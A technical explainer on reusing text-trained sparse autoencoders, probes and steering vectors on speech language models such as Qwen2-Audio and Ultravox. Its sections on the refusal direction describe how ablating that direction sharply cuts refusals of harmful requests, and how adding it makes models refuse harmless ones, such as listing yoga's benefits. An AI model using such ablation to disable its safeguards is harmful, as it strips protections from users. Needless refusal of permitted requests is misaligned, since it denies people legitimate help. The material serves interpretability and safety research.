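# Using text-trained sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors on speech input

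## How speech reaches a language model, and which text tools might be reused

A speech language model takes audio as input and answers in text, speech or both. Papers also call it a speech LLM, an SLM or a large audio-language model. Developers usually build one by taking an existing text language model, the *backbone*, and attaching components that turn sound into something the backbone can process. Interpretability researchers have already built tools for these text models. Sparse autoencoders split a network's internal state into many small parts that people can try to name. Probes read one property out of that state, and steering vectors push it in a chosen direction to change the model's behaviour. Researchers have fitted nearly all of these tools on text. Whether the tools still work when the same network processes speech depends a good deal on how the audio enters it.

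### From waveform to answer

Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a convenient example because *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for how it processes audio. The software resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second and computes a mel spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder then processes the table. It was initialised from the encoder of Whisper-large-v3, the largest of a family of speech recognisers trained on 680,000 hours of audio. According to *Whisper-AuT* (2026), the Whisper-large-v3 encoder has 32 layers and works on 30-second windows. A pooling layer shortens the sequence of vectors so that each one Qwen2-Audio's encoder outputs represents roughly 40 milliseconds of sound.

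At one vector per 40-millisecond slice of audio, the backbone receives 25 vectors a second. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) reports that English speech comes to about three or four text tokens a second, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A ten-second question therefore takes up about 250 places in the backbone's input when spoken and 30 to 40 when written. Each slice usually covers only part of a word.

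The backbone expects word embeddings of a certain length, so a *projector*, also called a connector or adapter, maps the encoder's vectors into that embedding space. In the notation of *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and projector $\mathcal{P}$ turn a recording $a$ into $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E}(a))$. The backbone then generates the answer one token at a time. The probability of each token depends on the projected vectors, the embeddings of any written text in the prompt and the part of the answer already produced.

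The projected vectors occupy the *audio positions*, places in the input sequence that would otherwise hold word embeddings. Ordinary text follows, including at least the few template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The last of these tokens is at the *readout position*, from which the backbone predicts the first word of its answer.

Qwen2-Audio outputs only text, and a model needs a further component to produce speech. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a later model from the same team that has one. Its backbone, called the Thinker, writes the text, and a second transformer, called the Talker, turns the Thinker's text and internal vectors into speech tokens. The Thinker is the natural place to reuse text-trained tools, since the Talker has no text-only ancestor on which such tools could have been fitted.

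### Three designs

Ultravox, from Fixie.ai, is the clearest example of projected continuous embeddings. The *Model Card for Ultravox* describes how this works in version 0.6: the developer writes a prompt containing a placeholder, which the software replaces with vectors computed from the audio. The backbone then generates text as usual. Qwen2.5-Omni belongs to the same group, with a Whisper-derived encoder and 40-millisecond frames like Qwen2-Audio's.

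Published accounts of Qwen2-Audio's design disagree, however, and the choice of tool depends on which is right. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) classes it as a cross-attention model, in which the audio stays outside the token sequence and the backbone accesses it through separate attention weights. It would then have no audio positions in the sense above. Lin and colleagues apply their encoder, projector and backbone scheme to it. The technical report by Chu and colleagues describes an encoder and a language model that predicts the next text token from the encoder's output and the text so far, but mentions neither a projector nor cross-attention. The parameter counts favour a projector design. *Qwen-Audio* (2023), which describes the predecessor model, gives 640 million parameters for its Whisper-large encoder and 7.7 billion for its text model, Qwen-7B. Together these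 already use up the 8.2 billion that Chu and colleagues report for all of Qwen2-Audio, which leaves no room for a stack of cross-attention layers.

Sources also disagree about the backbone. Billa names Qwen2-7B, while the technical report names Qwen-7B. The technical report is almost certainly right, because Billa's own measurements on Qwen2-Audio run to layer 31, counting from zero, and Qwen-7B has 32 layers while Qwen2-7B has 28. The difference matters because a tool fitted on Qwen2-7B takes vectors of 3,584 numbers and would not run on Qwen-7B's vectors, which have 4,096.

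The second design, described in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026), represents speech as numbered units instead of using a projector. A speech model such as HuBERT turns the recording into vectors, and a quantiser replaces each vector with the number of the nearest entry in a fixed list. Developers add these units to the language model's vocabulary. They take recordings with time-aligned transcripts and choose whether each word appears as text or as speech units, so a training sentence may open with three written words, continue as several dozen speech units and end in writing. The model learns to predict the next token, text or speech, and a separate decoder turns predicted speech units back into sound. Although the model is not trained to transcribe, Sternberg and colleagues could read the written form of the spoken word from its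 middle layers, which is one reason to expect text tools to find something there.

Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, differs from the other models. It is full-duplex, meaning it listens and produces sound at the same time, without turns. *RetroThinker* (2026) is an example of recent work that still builds on it. An audio codec called Mimi turns each 80 milliseconds of sound into eight tokens, giving 12.5 steps a second. At every step the backbone receives the sum of 17 learned embeddings: one for the text of Moshi's own speech, eight for Moshi's own audio and eight for the user's audio. A smaller transformer then generates the eight audio tokens to emit. Défossez and colleagues deliberately left out a text stream for the user's speech, because transcribing it in real time would have been hard and would have brought back the separate speech recogniser they wanted to avoid.

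Every input vector in Moshi mixes speech and text, so no position holds only one or the other. The prompt also never ends, so there is no final prompt position to read from. This makes it unclear where to apply a text tool that was fitted at the last token of a written prompt.

### The tools

All three tools work on the *residual stream*, the running vector that a transformer keeps at each position and that every layer adds to. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, $x_i^{(l)}$ is that vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, and one layer does this:

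$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention step brings in information from position $i$ and earlier positions, and the MLP step transforms each position separately. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one position. In a text model, the first activation, $x_i^{(1)}$, is a token's embedding, while at an audio position it is the projector's output. After that, the arithmetic and the vector length are the same in both cases, which is the only reason text-trained tools might be reusable on speech.

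A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In its common form an encoder computes the entries $f$ and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. The dictionary usually has many times more entries than the activation has dimensions. Each entry is a *feature*, with a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ as its direction. After training, researchers or the language models they use label each feature based on the passages where it is most active. A label therefore summarises the feature's behaviour on text and is only a hypothesis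 about its behaviour on speech.

A *linear probe* is a single-layer classifier, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b)$, that detects a property chosen in advance. It is trained on labelled activations while the language model stays fixed. Sternberg and colleagues trained theirs to identify the word being spoken, using five million positions in speech with known words. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a request is harmful, the probe reduces to one direction and a threshold. An accurate probe shows that the information is available in those activations, but not whether the network uses it.

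A *steering vector* does change the computation. The usual recipe is a difference of means, and the best-known result is the *refusal direction* of Arditi and colleagues. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, took the mean activation of each group, and subtracted:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

where $\mu$ is the harmful mean and $\nu$ the harmless one. Doing this at every layer, and at each template token after the instruction, gave a pool of candidates, from which they kept the one that worked best on a small validation set. They then intervened in two ways. Adding the vector at its own layer, $x' = x + r$, made the models refuse harmless requests; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. *Ablation* removes the part of every activation that lies along the direction, at all layers and positions:

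$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}x$$

with $\hat{r}$ the same vector scaled to length one. Refusal rates on harmful requests fell sharply. The result held in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Later work complicates the "single" in the title: *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks refusal directions down into SAE features and compares those features across categories of refused request.

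The recipe has variants that are easy to confuse. Lin and colleagues compute one of their vectors by subtracting the harmful mean from the safe one, which reverses its direction, and add it at each generated token. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, keep the harmful-minus-benign order but ablate at one layer at a time, then rescale each activation to its original length. Because the set-ups differ, their effect sizes are not comparable.

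### Why reuse is attractive

Public SAE dictionaries exist for several open text models, including Llama and Gemma models, and many come with feature labels, so much of the laborious work is already done. Building a dictionary for speech would mean collecting activations and training again, then having someone listen to clips to label the features.

The standard collections of harmful requests are also written, so Foo and Lee had to make their spoken versions by running written prompts through a speech synthesiser, as did Lin and colleagues. Foo and Lee point out that these speech models add a front end to a text model that already had its safety training. If the model learned to refuse from text, it is sensible to start looking for that tendency with a tool fitted on text.

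### Changed weights and changed input

A text-trained tool can fail on speech for two reasons, and the two failures can look the same. Audio training may have changed the backbone's weights, and speech is a new kind of input even for a backbone whose weights haven't changed. The models differ a great deal in how much audio training changed the backbone.

| Model | Text model it started from | What enters the backbone | Backbone during audio training |
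|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox v0.6 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 32B | Projected embeddings | Frozen |
| Ultravox v0.2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Projected embeddings | Frozen, then fine-tuned with LoRA |
| DeSTA2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Projected embeddings plus a written transcript | Frozen |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B | Projected embeddings | Trained |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5 | Projected embeddings | Frozen in stage one, then trained |
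| Interleaved models of Sternberg and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 | Speech units and text tokens | Trained |
| Moshi | Helium | Sum of 17 token embeddings | Trained |

Ultravox's backbone is frozen in the current version, but the *Model Card for Ultravox* for version 0.2 describes a second training stage that tuned Llama 3 with LoRA, a method that learns a small correction to the weights. For Qwen2-Audio, Chu and colleagues list the language model's parameters as trainable and do not say whether they held them fixed in any stage, so it is safer to assume that training changed them. DeSTA2.5's backbone is frozen, but Foo and Lee note that the model also inserts a speech recogniser's transcript into the input, so a text tool that works on DeSTA2.5 may work because of the transcript.

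"Trained" also covers very different amounts of training. Qwen2.5-Omni's second stage unfroze all parameters and added about 1.2 trillion tokens of image, video and audio data. Moshi had a million steps of audio pre-training, and Défossez and colleagues used text-only batches for half of that training to preserve Helium's text abilities. But a network can keep an ability while its internal directions rotate, and steering vectors and SAEs depend on those directions.

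When the backbone is frozen, its weights are the same for speech as for text, and only the input differs. A text model's input vectors always come from its embedding table, which has about 152,000 rows with Qwen's tokeniser, whereas a projector can output any vector. Ultravox trains the model to match the text backbone's output scores, but this objective doesn't require the layers in between to match. Audio positions may also already contain information about later words, because Whisper's encoder attends across the whole clip, while a written token's activation can draw only on the text up to that point. Qwen2.5-Omni limits this look-ahead to blocks of two seconds.

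Switching from text to speech changes less at the readout position. The token there is the same template token whether the user typed or spoke, and speech reaches it only through attention to earlier positions. The standard refusal direction comes from this part of the prompt. An SAE run over a whole spoken question must also process the audio positions themselves, which is a harder test, so the refusal direction working on speech is little evidence that the SAE will.

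*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a refusal direction found in one language also works in another within the same model. This is encouraging for reusing directions on new kinds of input when the weights are unchanged, but it is weak evidence for speech, because text in another language still enters through the embedding table and the model was probably trained on that language.

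Three runs can separate the effect of changed weights from the effect of spoken input: the original text model on a written prompt, the speech model on the same written prompt, and the speech model on the prompt read aloud. Any loss in a tool's performance between the first and second runs comes from the weights, and any loss between the second and third comes from the input. If the backbone stayed frozen during audio training, the first two runs are identical. The best direct evidence so far covers only the change in input. Foo and Lee found that a refusal direction fitted on text transfers to speech in Qwen2.5-Omni, but they fitted it by passing written prompts through the speech model's own backbone, after audio training had already changed it. A dictionary trained on the original Qwen2.5 would also have to work with the changed weights.

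## Setting up a fair comparison of speech and text

A text-fitted tool can do worse on a recording than on the written prompt because the model misheard a word, or because the model represents heard words differently from read ones even when it hears them all correctly. Three runs are not enough to distinguish these causes, so a full test adds a fourth, in which the speech model reads an automatic transcript of the recording.

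### The four runs

This example uses a probe fitted on the original model's text activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The test set has equal numbers of both, so guessing scores 50%. The accuracies below are invented.

| Run | Model | Input | What the change from the row above isolates | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Text model before audio training | Written prompt | – | 94% |
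| Adapted text | Speech model | Same written prompt | Changed weights | 88% |
| Transcript | Speech model | Automatic transcript of the recording | Transcription errors | 85% |
| Audio | Speech model | Recording | Changed input | 71% |

Of the 23 points the probe loses, 6 are due to the changed weights, 3 to transcription errors and 14 to the switch from text to speech input. Refitting the probe on text inside the speech model would address only the 6 points due to the changed weights.

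Researchers have used parts of this design to compare a model's answers, but not to compare tools that work on its internals. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built eight speech models from four text models and ran all the conditions above except the transcript one. Performance fell by 25% on average between original text and audio, with 8.79% due to fine-tuning and 16.46% to the switch from text to speech.

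Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, define the same two losses on the models' predictions, so no benchmark is necessary. Let $Q$ be the original model, $P$ the speech model, $w$ a text and $c$ the same content with some or all of it as speech. Then forgetting $F$ and misalignment $M$ are

$$F = \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(w_{i+1}\mid w_{\le i}) \,\|\, P(w_{i+1}\mid w_{\le i})\big)$$

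$$M = \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(w_{i+1}\mid w_{\le i}) \,\|\, P(w_{i+1}\mid c_{\le i})\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. $F$ is useful next to a probe's scores. If $F$ is close to zero and the probe still loses 6 points on adapted text, the model's behaviour on text survived audio training but the directions the probe reads have moved.

The transcript run is the easiest to get wrong. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for it. The study tested Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,000 reasoning questions, with identical instructions for each format, and the model scored 74.1% on text, 71.5% on transcripts and 61.5% on audio. Keeping the instructions identical matters because text accuracy on that benchmark ranged from 62.4% to 74.1% across the study's evaluation settings, a spread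 about as large as the drop from text to audio. On another benchmark and in a different setting, transcripts scored 11 points below audio. Hsu and colleagues warn that such comparisons mix transcription errors with changes in input format. For example, a transcriber may drop the label "option B" or write "two" for "2", which can lower the score for reasons that have little to do with how well the speech was heard.

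The transcript also has to go to the right language model. When Billa compared Ultravox with a transcribe-then-answer pipeline, using a different language model in the pipeline lowered the measured agreement between the two systems by up to 0.13 on Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 1. Billa's matched pipeline runs the original text model on the transcript, which is the same as the transcript run here only if the speech model's backbone was frozen rather than retrained.

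Even with a clean transcript run, the last step changes more than the format. The transcriber and the speech model get different words wrong, and the recording also includes the speaker's voice, pauses and emphasis. One partial check is to repeat the comparison on recordings that the transcriber got exactly right. If most of the 14-point difference remains, unclear audio is unlikely to explain it.

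### Pairing the material

Each item needs a written and a spoken version with the same words. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well synthetic speech can replace real recordings. The study made several synthetic copies of each of 507 Turkish recordings, including one in a stock voice, one in a clone of the speaker's voice, and versions with the original recording's background noise and frequency response. It then ran speech recognisers on the recordings and copies, and calculated how many randomly drawn real recordings would estimate the true error rate as well as each synthetic set. With six recognisers, the stock voices of three synthesisers were equivalent to 9, 56 and 2 real recordings. The best copies, which were cloned voices with the recording conditions added, were equivalent to 122, compared with 251 for the real recordings themselves.

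For a paired study, it matters more that the same sentences are hard in real and synthetic speech than that the overall error rates match. With one synthesiser, cloning the speaker raised the correlation between sentence difficulty in the two versions from 0.41 to 0.55. But the synthesiser with the highest correlation, 0.62, produced speech that was far too easy to recognise, with error rates 10 points below those for real speech. A synthetic set can therefore reproduce which sentences fail without matching how many fail. These results are for speech recognisers, so they are only indirect evidence about a language model's activations.

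A small check on speech language models themselves is more reassuring. *Hearing is Believing* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view), had three people record 100 maths questions. Qwen2-Audio answered 47% correctly in the synthetic voice and 49% on average in the human ones. One of the two sycophancy scores changed more, from 23.5% to 29.7%. A sensible compromise is to develop the test on synthetic speech and repeat the final comparison on a few hundred human recordings. Foo and Lee have not yet done this in their refusal-direction work, where they tried three further synthetic voices but no human one.

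The harmful and harmless prompts also need to match in topic and form. Foo and Lee matched the topic, for example by pairing a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. Harmless prompts like this, called *hard negatives*, stop a tool from succeeding just by detecting the topic. But Foo and Lee generated the harmless prompts from templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary commands. When they refitted the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts, its effect on the model's leaning towards refusal shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, so a good part of the original effect may reflect the template.

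Text probes have the same weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes that scored 99% to 100% on four collections of malicious prompts but only 18% to 37% on versions that controlled for surface patterns. The probes had learned instruction format and trigger words. This mistake is easy to misread as success because the probe separates the classes almost perfectly at every layer, including early ones where the direction has almost no effect on the answer. Minimal pairs are a better design. For example, "Write an email that tricks staff into sharing passwords" could be paired with "Write an email that warns staff against sharing passwords", with both spoken in the same voice.

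The fitting text and the test audio shouldn't contain the same sentences, because shared wording may then explain the transfer. Foo and Lee tested this by fitting on 541 pairs and testing on 47 paraphrased clips from other items. They kept a paraphrase only if its token overlap with the original (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either) was below 0.3 and a language model rated its intent as preserved. Three quarters of the effect remained, so shared wording can't explain all of it.

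### Matching positions

In the interleaved models of Sternberg and colleagues, the median spoken word covers six speech tokens, so a written token's activation has no obvious counterpart in speech. The simplest solution is to compare activations at the readout position, but that doesn't help with an SAE feature that should respond to a particular word in the middle of a question.

*Pooling* averages the activations over a word or the whole recording. It is easy and stable, but it dilutes brief signals. For example, a feature active at only two of six positions is reduced to a third of its active value. With an SAE, it is better to run the SAE at every position and then pool the feature values, because the average of several activations may be a vector that the network never produces.

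A third option is to take the *best position within a word*. Sternberg and colleagues used the model's output layer to decode text from intermediate activations, and counted a success if the spoken word was among the top ten candidates. In their strongest model, 61.7% of words were decoded at some position in their span, 33.9% at the last position and only 9.2% at the first. When a word was decoded at a given layer, 82% of the time this happened at no more than two positions. Picking the best position is therefore reasonable, but it gives the tool several attempts per word, and any control must get the same number. Using the last quarter of the word, where the success rate was 38.6%, is a stricter default.

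These word spans come from timestamps that a speech recogniser produced, so they don't depend on the activations under test. *Dynamic time warping* (DTW) does without timestamps and matches the two sequences by similarity. For each audio position $i$ and text token $j$, it computes a cost and then the cheapest way to reach that pair:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \cos(h_i^{S}, h_j^{T}), \qquad D_{ij} = c_{ij} + \min(D_{i-1,j},\; D_{i,j-1},\; D_{i-1,j-1})$$

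Here $h^S$ and $h^T$ are the speech and text activations at one layer. The path runs from the first pair to the last without moving backwards, so several audio positions can share one token but the words stay in order.

DTW can make the comparison circular, because it selects similar pairs and the researcher then measures how similar they are. Hsu and colleagues reduce this risk by computing the path once per item, at layer 10 or 20 depending on the benchmark, and reusing it at every other layer. They average the audio positions that share a token, or take only the middle one to check that averaging didn't create the result. They also shuffle the text positions, which should destroy any real match. In a separate check, they pair each recording with the wrong question and don't match positions at all. This check supported their finding less consistently than the shuffling did.

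Xiang and colleagues instead match each text token to the most similar audio position, without constraining the order. The matches still ran mostly in order, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 at the end of training. Unlike DTW, this method doesn't assume that order, so finding it is evidence of a real correspondence.

### The transfer ratio and its controls

A low score on audio has two possible meanings: the text tool doesn't fit speech, or the speech activations don't contain the information. A tool fitted on speech separates them. The *transfer ratio* is

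$$T = \frac{E(\text{text-fitted tool on speech})}{E(\text{speech-fitted tool on speech})}$$

where $E$ is the effect above the level of no effect. For a probe that level is chance accuracy; for steering it is zero change in behaviour; for an SAE, $E$ can be the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary rebuilds. Suppose a speech-fitted probe in the invented example scores 86%. The ratio is then $(71-50)/(86-50)$, or 0.58. Dividing the raw accuracies gives a flattering 0.83. If the speech-fitted probe had reached only 72%, the ratio would be 0.95, and the problem would lie with the activations or the test material.

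The speech-fitted tool serves as a ceiling only if it was fitted with the same number of items, at the same layer and the same positions, as the text-fitted tool. The ratio also cannot reveal a flaw that both tools share. Foo and Lee report a ratio of 0.99 for a text-fitted refusal direction in Qwen2.5-Omni, but they fitted both directions with the templated harmless prompts, so a shared response to the template would also raise the ratio.

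Other controls deal with such flaws. Random directions test whether any disturbance of the same kind would have had as large an effect, but they are a weak baseline. In Foo and Lee's main test, they moved the refusal measure by at most 0.02, while directions fitted between two groups of harmless prompts moved it by 0.47 on average and by as much as 1.89. That maximum is slightly larger than the 1.79 left after the refit with natural prompts, so harmless-versus-harmless directions are the more informative comparison. A method that removes many directions at once needs a control that removes the same number of random ones, because removing 159 random dimensions cut Ultravox's accuracy on Billa's commonsense questions from 70.4% to 58.6%.

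For tools that read words, Sternberg and colleagues compare each word with 20 others of similar frequency, scored by the same rules. In one test, the right words reached 68% and these controls reached 15%, so a score of 15% for the right words would have been no better than the controls. Held-out categories provide a similar check for harmfulness. Foo and Lee fitted their harmfulness direction without any prompts about drugs, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons or fraud, then tested it on prompts about those topics.

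Several other mistakes also leave a recognisable pattern:

| Mistake | How it shows in the results | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parent model or chat template | Original-text and adapted-text scores differ although the backbone stayed frozen | Compare activations on one written prompt; they should agree up to rounding |
| Transcript and written prompt differ in format | The transcript run loses points even where every word is right | Give the written prompt the transcript's punctuation and number style |
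| Harmful and harmless clips differ in voice or loudness | The speech-fitted probe beats every text run | Swap the voices between the two groups |
| Control words get fewer positions than target words | Long words score better than short ones | Apply the same best-position rule to both |
| Steering vector has the wrong length for speech activations | Ablation transfers but adding the vector does little | Scale the vector to the typical activation length on speech |
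| Too little speech data for the ceiling | The transfer ratio is well above 1 | Fit on more speech and report both effects, not just the ratio |

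## Measuring how close speech and text activations are, layer by layer

Calculating a transfer ratio at one layer requires two fitted tools and labelled examples in both speech and text. Comparing the activations directly requires only recordings and their texts, and running each through the model once gives a score for every layer. But each of the common measures leaves something out or mixes several things together, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a tool fitted on text will work on speech.

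### What each measure ignores

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of a speech activation $x$ and a text activation $y$. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between them, and the two are related:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x^{\mathsf{T}}y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}, \qquad \|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\|x\|\,\|y\|\cos(x,y)$$

Unlike cosine similarity, Euclidean distance depends on the length of the activations, which usually grows with depth. This makes it hard to interpret across layers. In LLaMA-Omni, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B, Hsu and colleagues measured lengths of about 5 at block 8 and 40 to 45 at the last block. For example, two vectors of length 5 with a cosine of 0.5 are 5 apart, while two vectors of length 40 with a cosine of 0.9 are about 18 apart. The distance more than triples even though the directions are closer.

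Cosine has a different weakness, because a large component shared by all activations can make unrelated sentences look similar. If every activation has a component of 10 along one shared direction and a component of 1 that depends on the sentence, two unrelated sentences have a cosine of about 0.99. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that this happens in practice in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. Using the activations of MLP neurons in three speech models, they compared recordings of, say, angry voices with sentences stating that the speaker is angry. Whether the two labels matched explained under 2% of the variation in cosine for emotion, gender and language, and at most 9.7% for animal sounds. Offsets unrelated to the match explained 88% to 100%. When they compared only the 100 or 200 neurons most specific to each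 label, matching explained 9% to 92%. The study tested properties of the sound rather than the words, but in either case a raw cosine of 0.9 means little without scores for mismatched pairs.

The *U-Score* does this comparison. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, a method for detecting harmful prompts, subtract the average cosine of mismatched pairs from that of matched pairs. For recordings $s_i$ and their transcripts $t_i$, each averaged over its positions,

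$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(s_i,t_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(s_i,t_j)$$

The subtraction doesn't completely remove the effect of a shared offset. In the invented case above, the offset lowers the U-Score from 1 to 0.01 even if the sentence-dependent parts match perfectly. A layer can therefore score low because its offset is large. Random mismatches are also easy to tell apart by topic alone, so hard negatives make a stricter baseline.

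*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) works on whole sets of activations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the speech and text activations, with one matched pair per row, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf{T}}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf{T}}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf{T}}Y\|_F}$$

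where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Put another way, CKA builds a table of how similar the speech activations are to one another, builds the same table for text, and takes the cosine between the two tables. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one set is rotated, shifted or uniformly scaled. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, because two networks trained from different random starting points can learn the same arrangement in different coordinates. Someone reusing a probe inside one network has the opposite need, since the probe is fixed in those coordinates.

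CKA is also inflated when there are few rows and many columns. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation for random data that reduces to $P/(P+n+1)$ when both sets have $n$ rows and $P$ columns. For a 50-token question and activations of 3,584 numbers, pure noise would score about 0.99. Real activations can score far lower, probably because a few directions carry most of their variance, so noise isn't the right baseline either. The paper recommends a debiased version of CKA and a control that shuffles the rows.

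| Measure | What leaves it unchanged | How it can mislead about a text-fitted tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Changes of length | High for unrelated pairs if all activations share an offset |
| Euclidean distance | Only changes that affect both vectors alike, such as a common shift or rotation | Rises with depth simply because activations get longer |
| U-Score | Changes of length | Low where a large offset hides a good match |
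| Linear CKA | Rotation, shift or uniform scaling of either set | High even if the tool's direction has moved |

### A perfect CKA score with a useless probe

In an invented example with four prompts, each activation has only two numbers. A probe fitted on text labels a prompt harmful if the first number is positive.

| Prompt | Text activation | Speech activation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
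| Harmful B | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Harmless C | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| Harmless D | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

The probe gets all four right on text. On speech it misses A and raises a false alarm on D, which is no better than guessing. CKA is still exactly 1, because the speech activations are the text activations rotated by 90 degrees, and rotation doesn't change CKA. A probe fitted on speech would use the second number and get all four right, so the transfer ratio is 0.

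Shifting or scaling the activations does less damage. If speech only added 3 to the first number of each text activation, the probe would classify every prompt as harmful, but the harmful ones would still score higher, so a new threshold would correct the classifications. If speech halved every activation, this probe would still work, but a steering vector sized for text would be twice as large relative to the activations, and an SAE's thresholds would no longer be suitable. CKA stays at 1 in both cases.

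Conversely, a low CKA doesn't prove that a particular direction fails on speech. If the first two numbers stay as they are in text and speech gets a third number for the speaker's voice, with values of 6, −6, −6 and 6, CKA drops to 0.11. The text probe still gets everything right because it doesn't use the third number.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains why high linear CKA implies that speech and text activations match well once the best rotation and scaling have been fitted. Fitting that rotation requires paired speech and text, and a text-trained tool applied unchanged to speech doesn't include it.

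### Direction, length and the modality gap

Earlier work had already suggested that speech and text stay some distance apart. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared sentences in 30 languages. In two of three models, a written sentence was usually closer to its nearest written translation than to its own recording. The exception, SONAR, was trained explicitly to bring speech and text together. None of the three is a current speech language model.

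Xiang and colleagues compared speech and text activations across the layers of their eight speech models, averaging the activations over each sequence. Cosine similarity rose with depth in every model and rose further during training, while Euclidean distance also rose with depth. They concluded that directions converge while magnitudes diverge, and Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise the result the same way in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*. However, the rise in distance does not establish that magnitudes diverge, because distance can also rise when speech and text activations lengthen together.

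Cosine, CKA and the U-Score would all miss differences in activation length, so measuring length directly is more useful here. Hsu and colleagues found that speech activations in Qwen2-Audio were up to 45 times as long as text activations in some blocks. The backbone normalises activations before each attention step, and after that the lengths differed by at most 25%. This largely protects the model's own computation from the mismatch, but it doesn't protect an SAE or steering vector that works on the residual stream before normalisation. A steering vector sized for text might be too short to have any effect on speech in those blocks.

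Cosine similarity doesn't rise with depth in every model. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that it falls in a 7-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. The choice of positions may partly explain the disagreement, since Xiang and colleagues average over the question, while Wang and colleagues train on a similarity averaged over the reasoning the model writes in reply.

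Xiang and colleagues tested whether better alignment goes with a smaller modality gap, the loss of accuracy when a question is spoken. Average cosine similarity explained 75% of the variation in the gap for models tuned with LoRA ($R^2 = 0.75$), compared with 39% for models with full fine-tuning. Their *Alignment Path Score*, which averages the similarity between each text token and its matched audio position over all layers, explained 81% for the LoRA models.

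However, each data point is a training checkpoint, and several come from the same run. In the LoRA version of Qwen2.5-7B, the gap fell from 40.9 points after 2,000 steps to 19.0 after 10,000, while alignment improved over the same steps. Anything else that improves steadily during training would also correlate with the gap.

So Xiang and colleagues also changed the activations. At selected audio positions, they either turned the vector to match the direction of the corresponding text vector, or kept its direction and gave it the text vector's length. They tested both changes on spoken factual questions.

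| Model and training | Unchanged speech | Direction matched | Length matched | Written question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 33.5% | 38.5% | 37.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 38.9% | 40.5% | 38.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 36.5% | 32.9% | 31.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 45.8% | 49.2% | 42.9% | 53.2% |

These figures are for changing only the three worst-matched positions. Matching direction helped three of the four models and matching length helped one, so direction seems to matter more. But the method takes its directions from the correct written question, so it can also repair mishearing. In one example, the model heard "Brittany" as "Britain", and the correction restored the right region.

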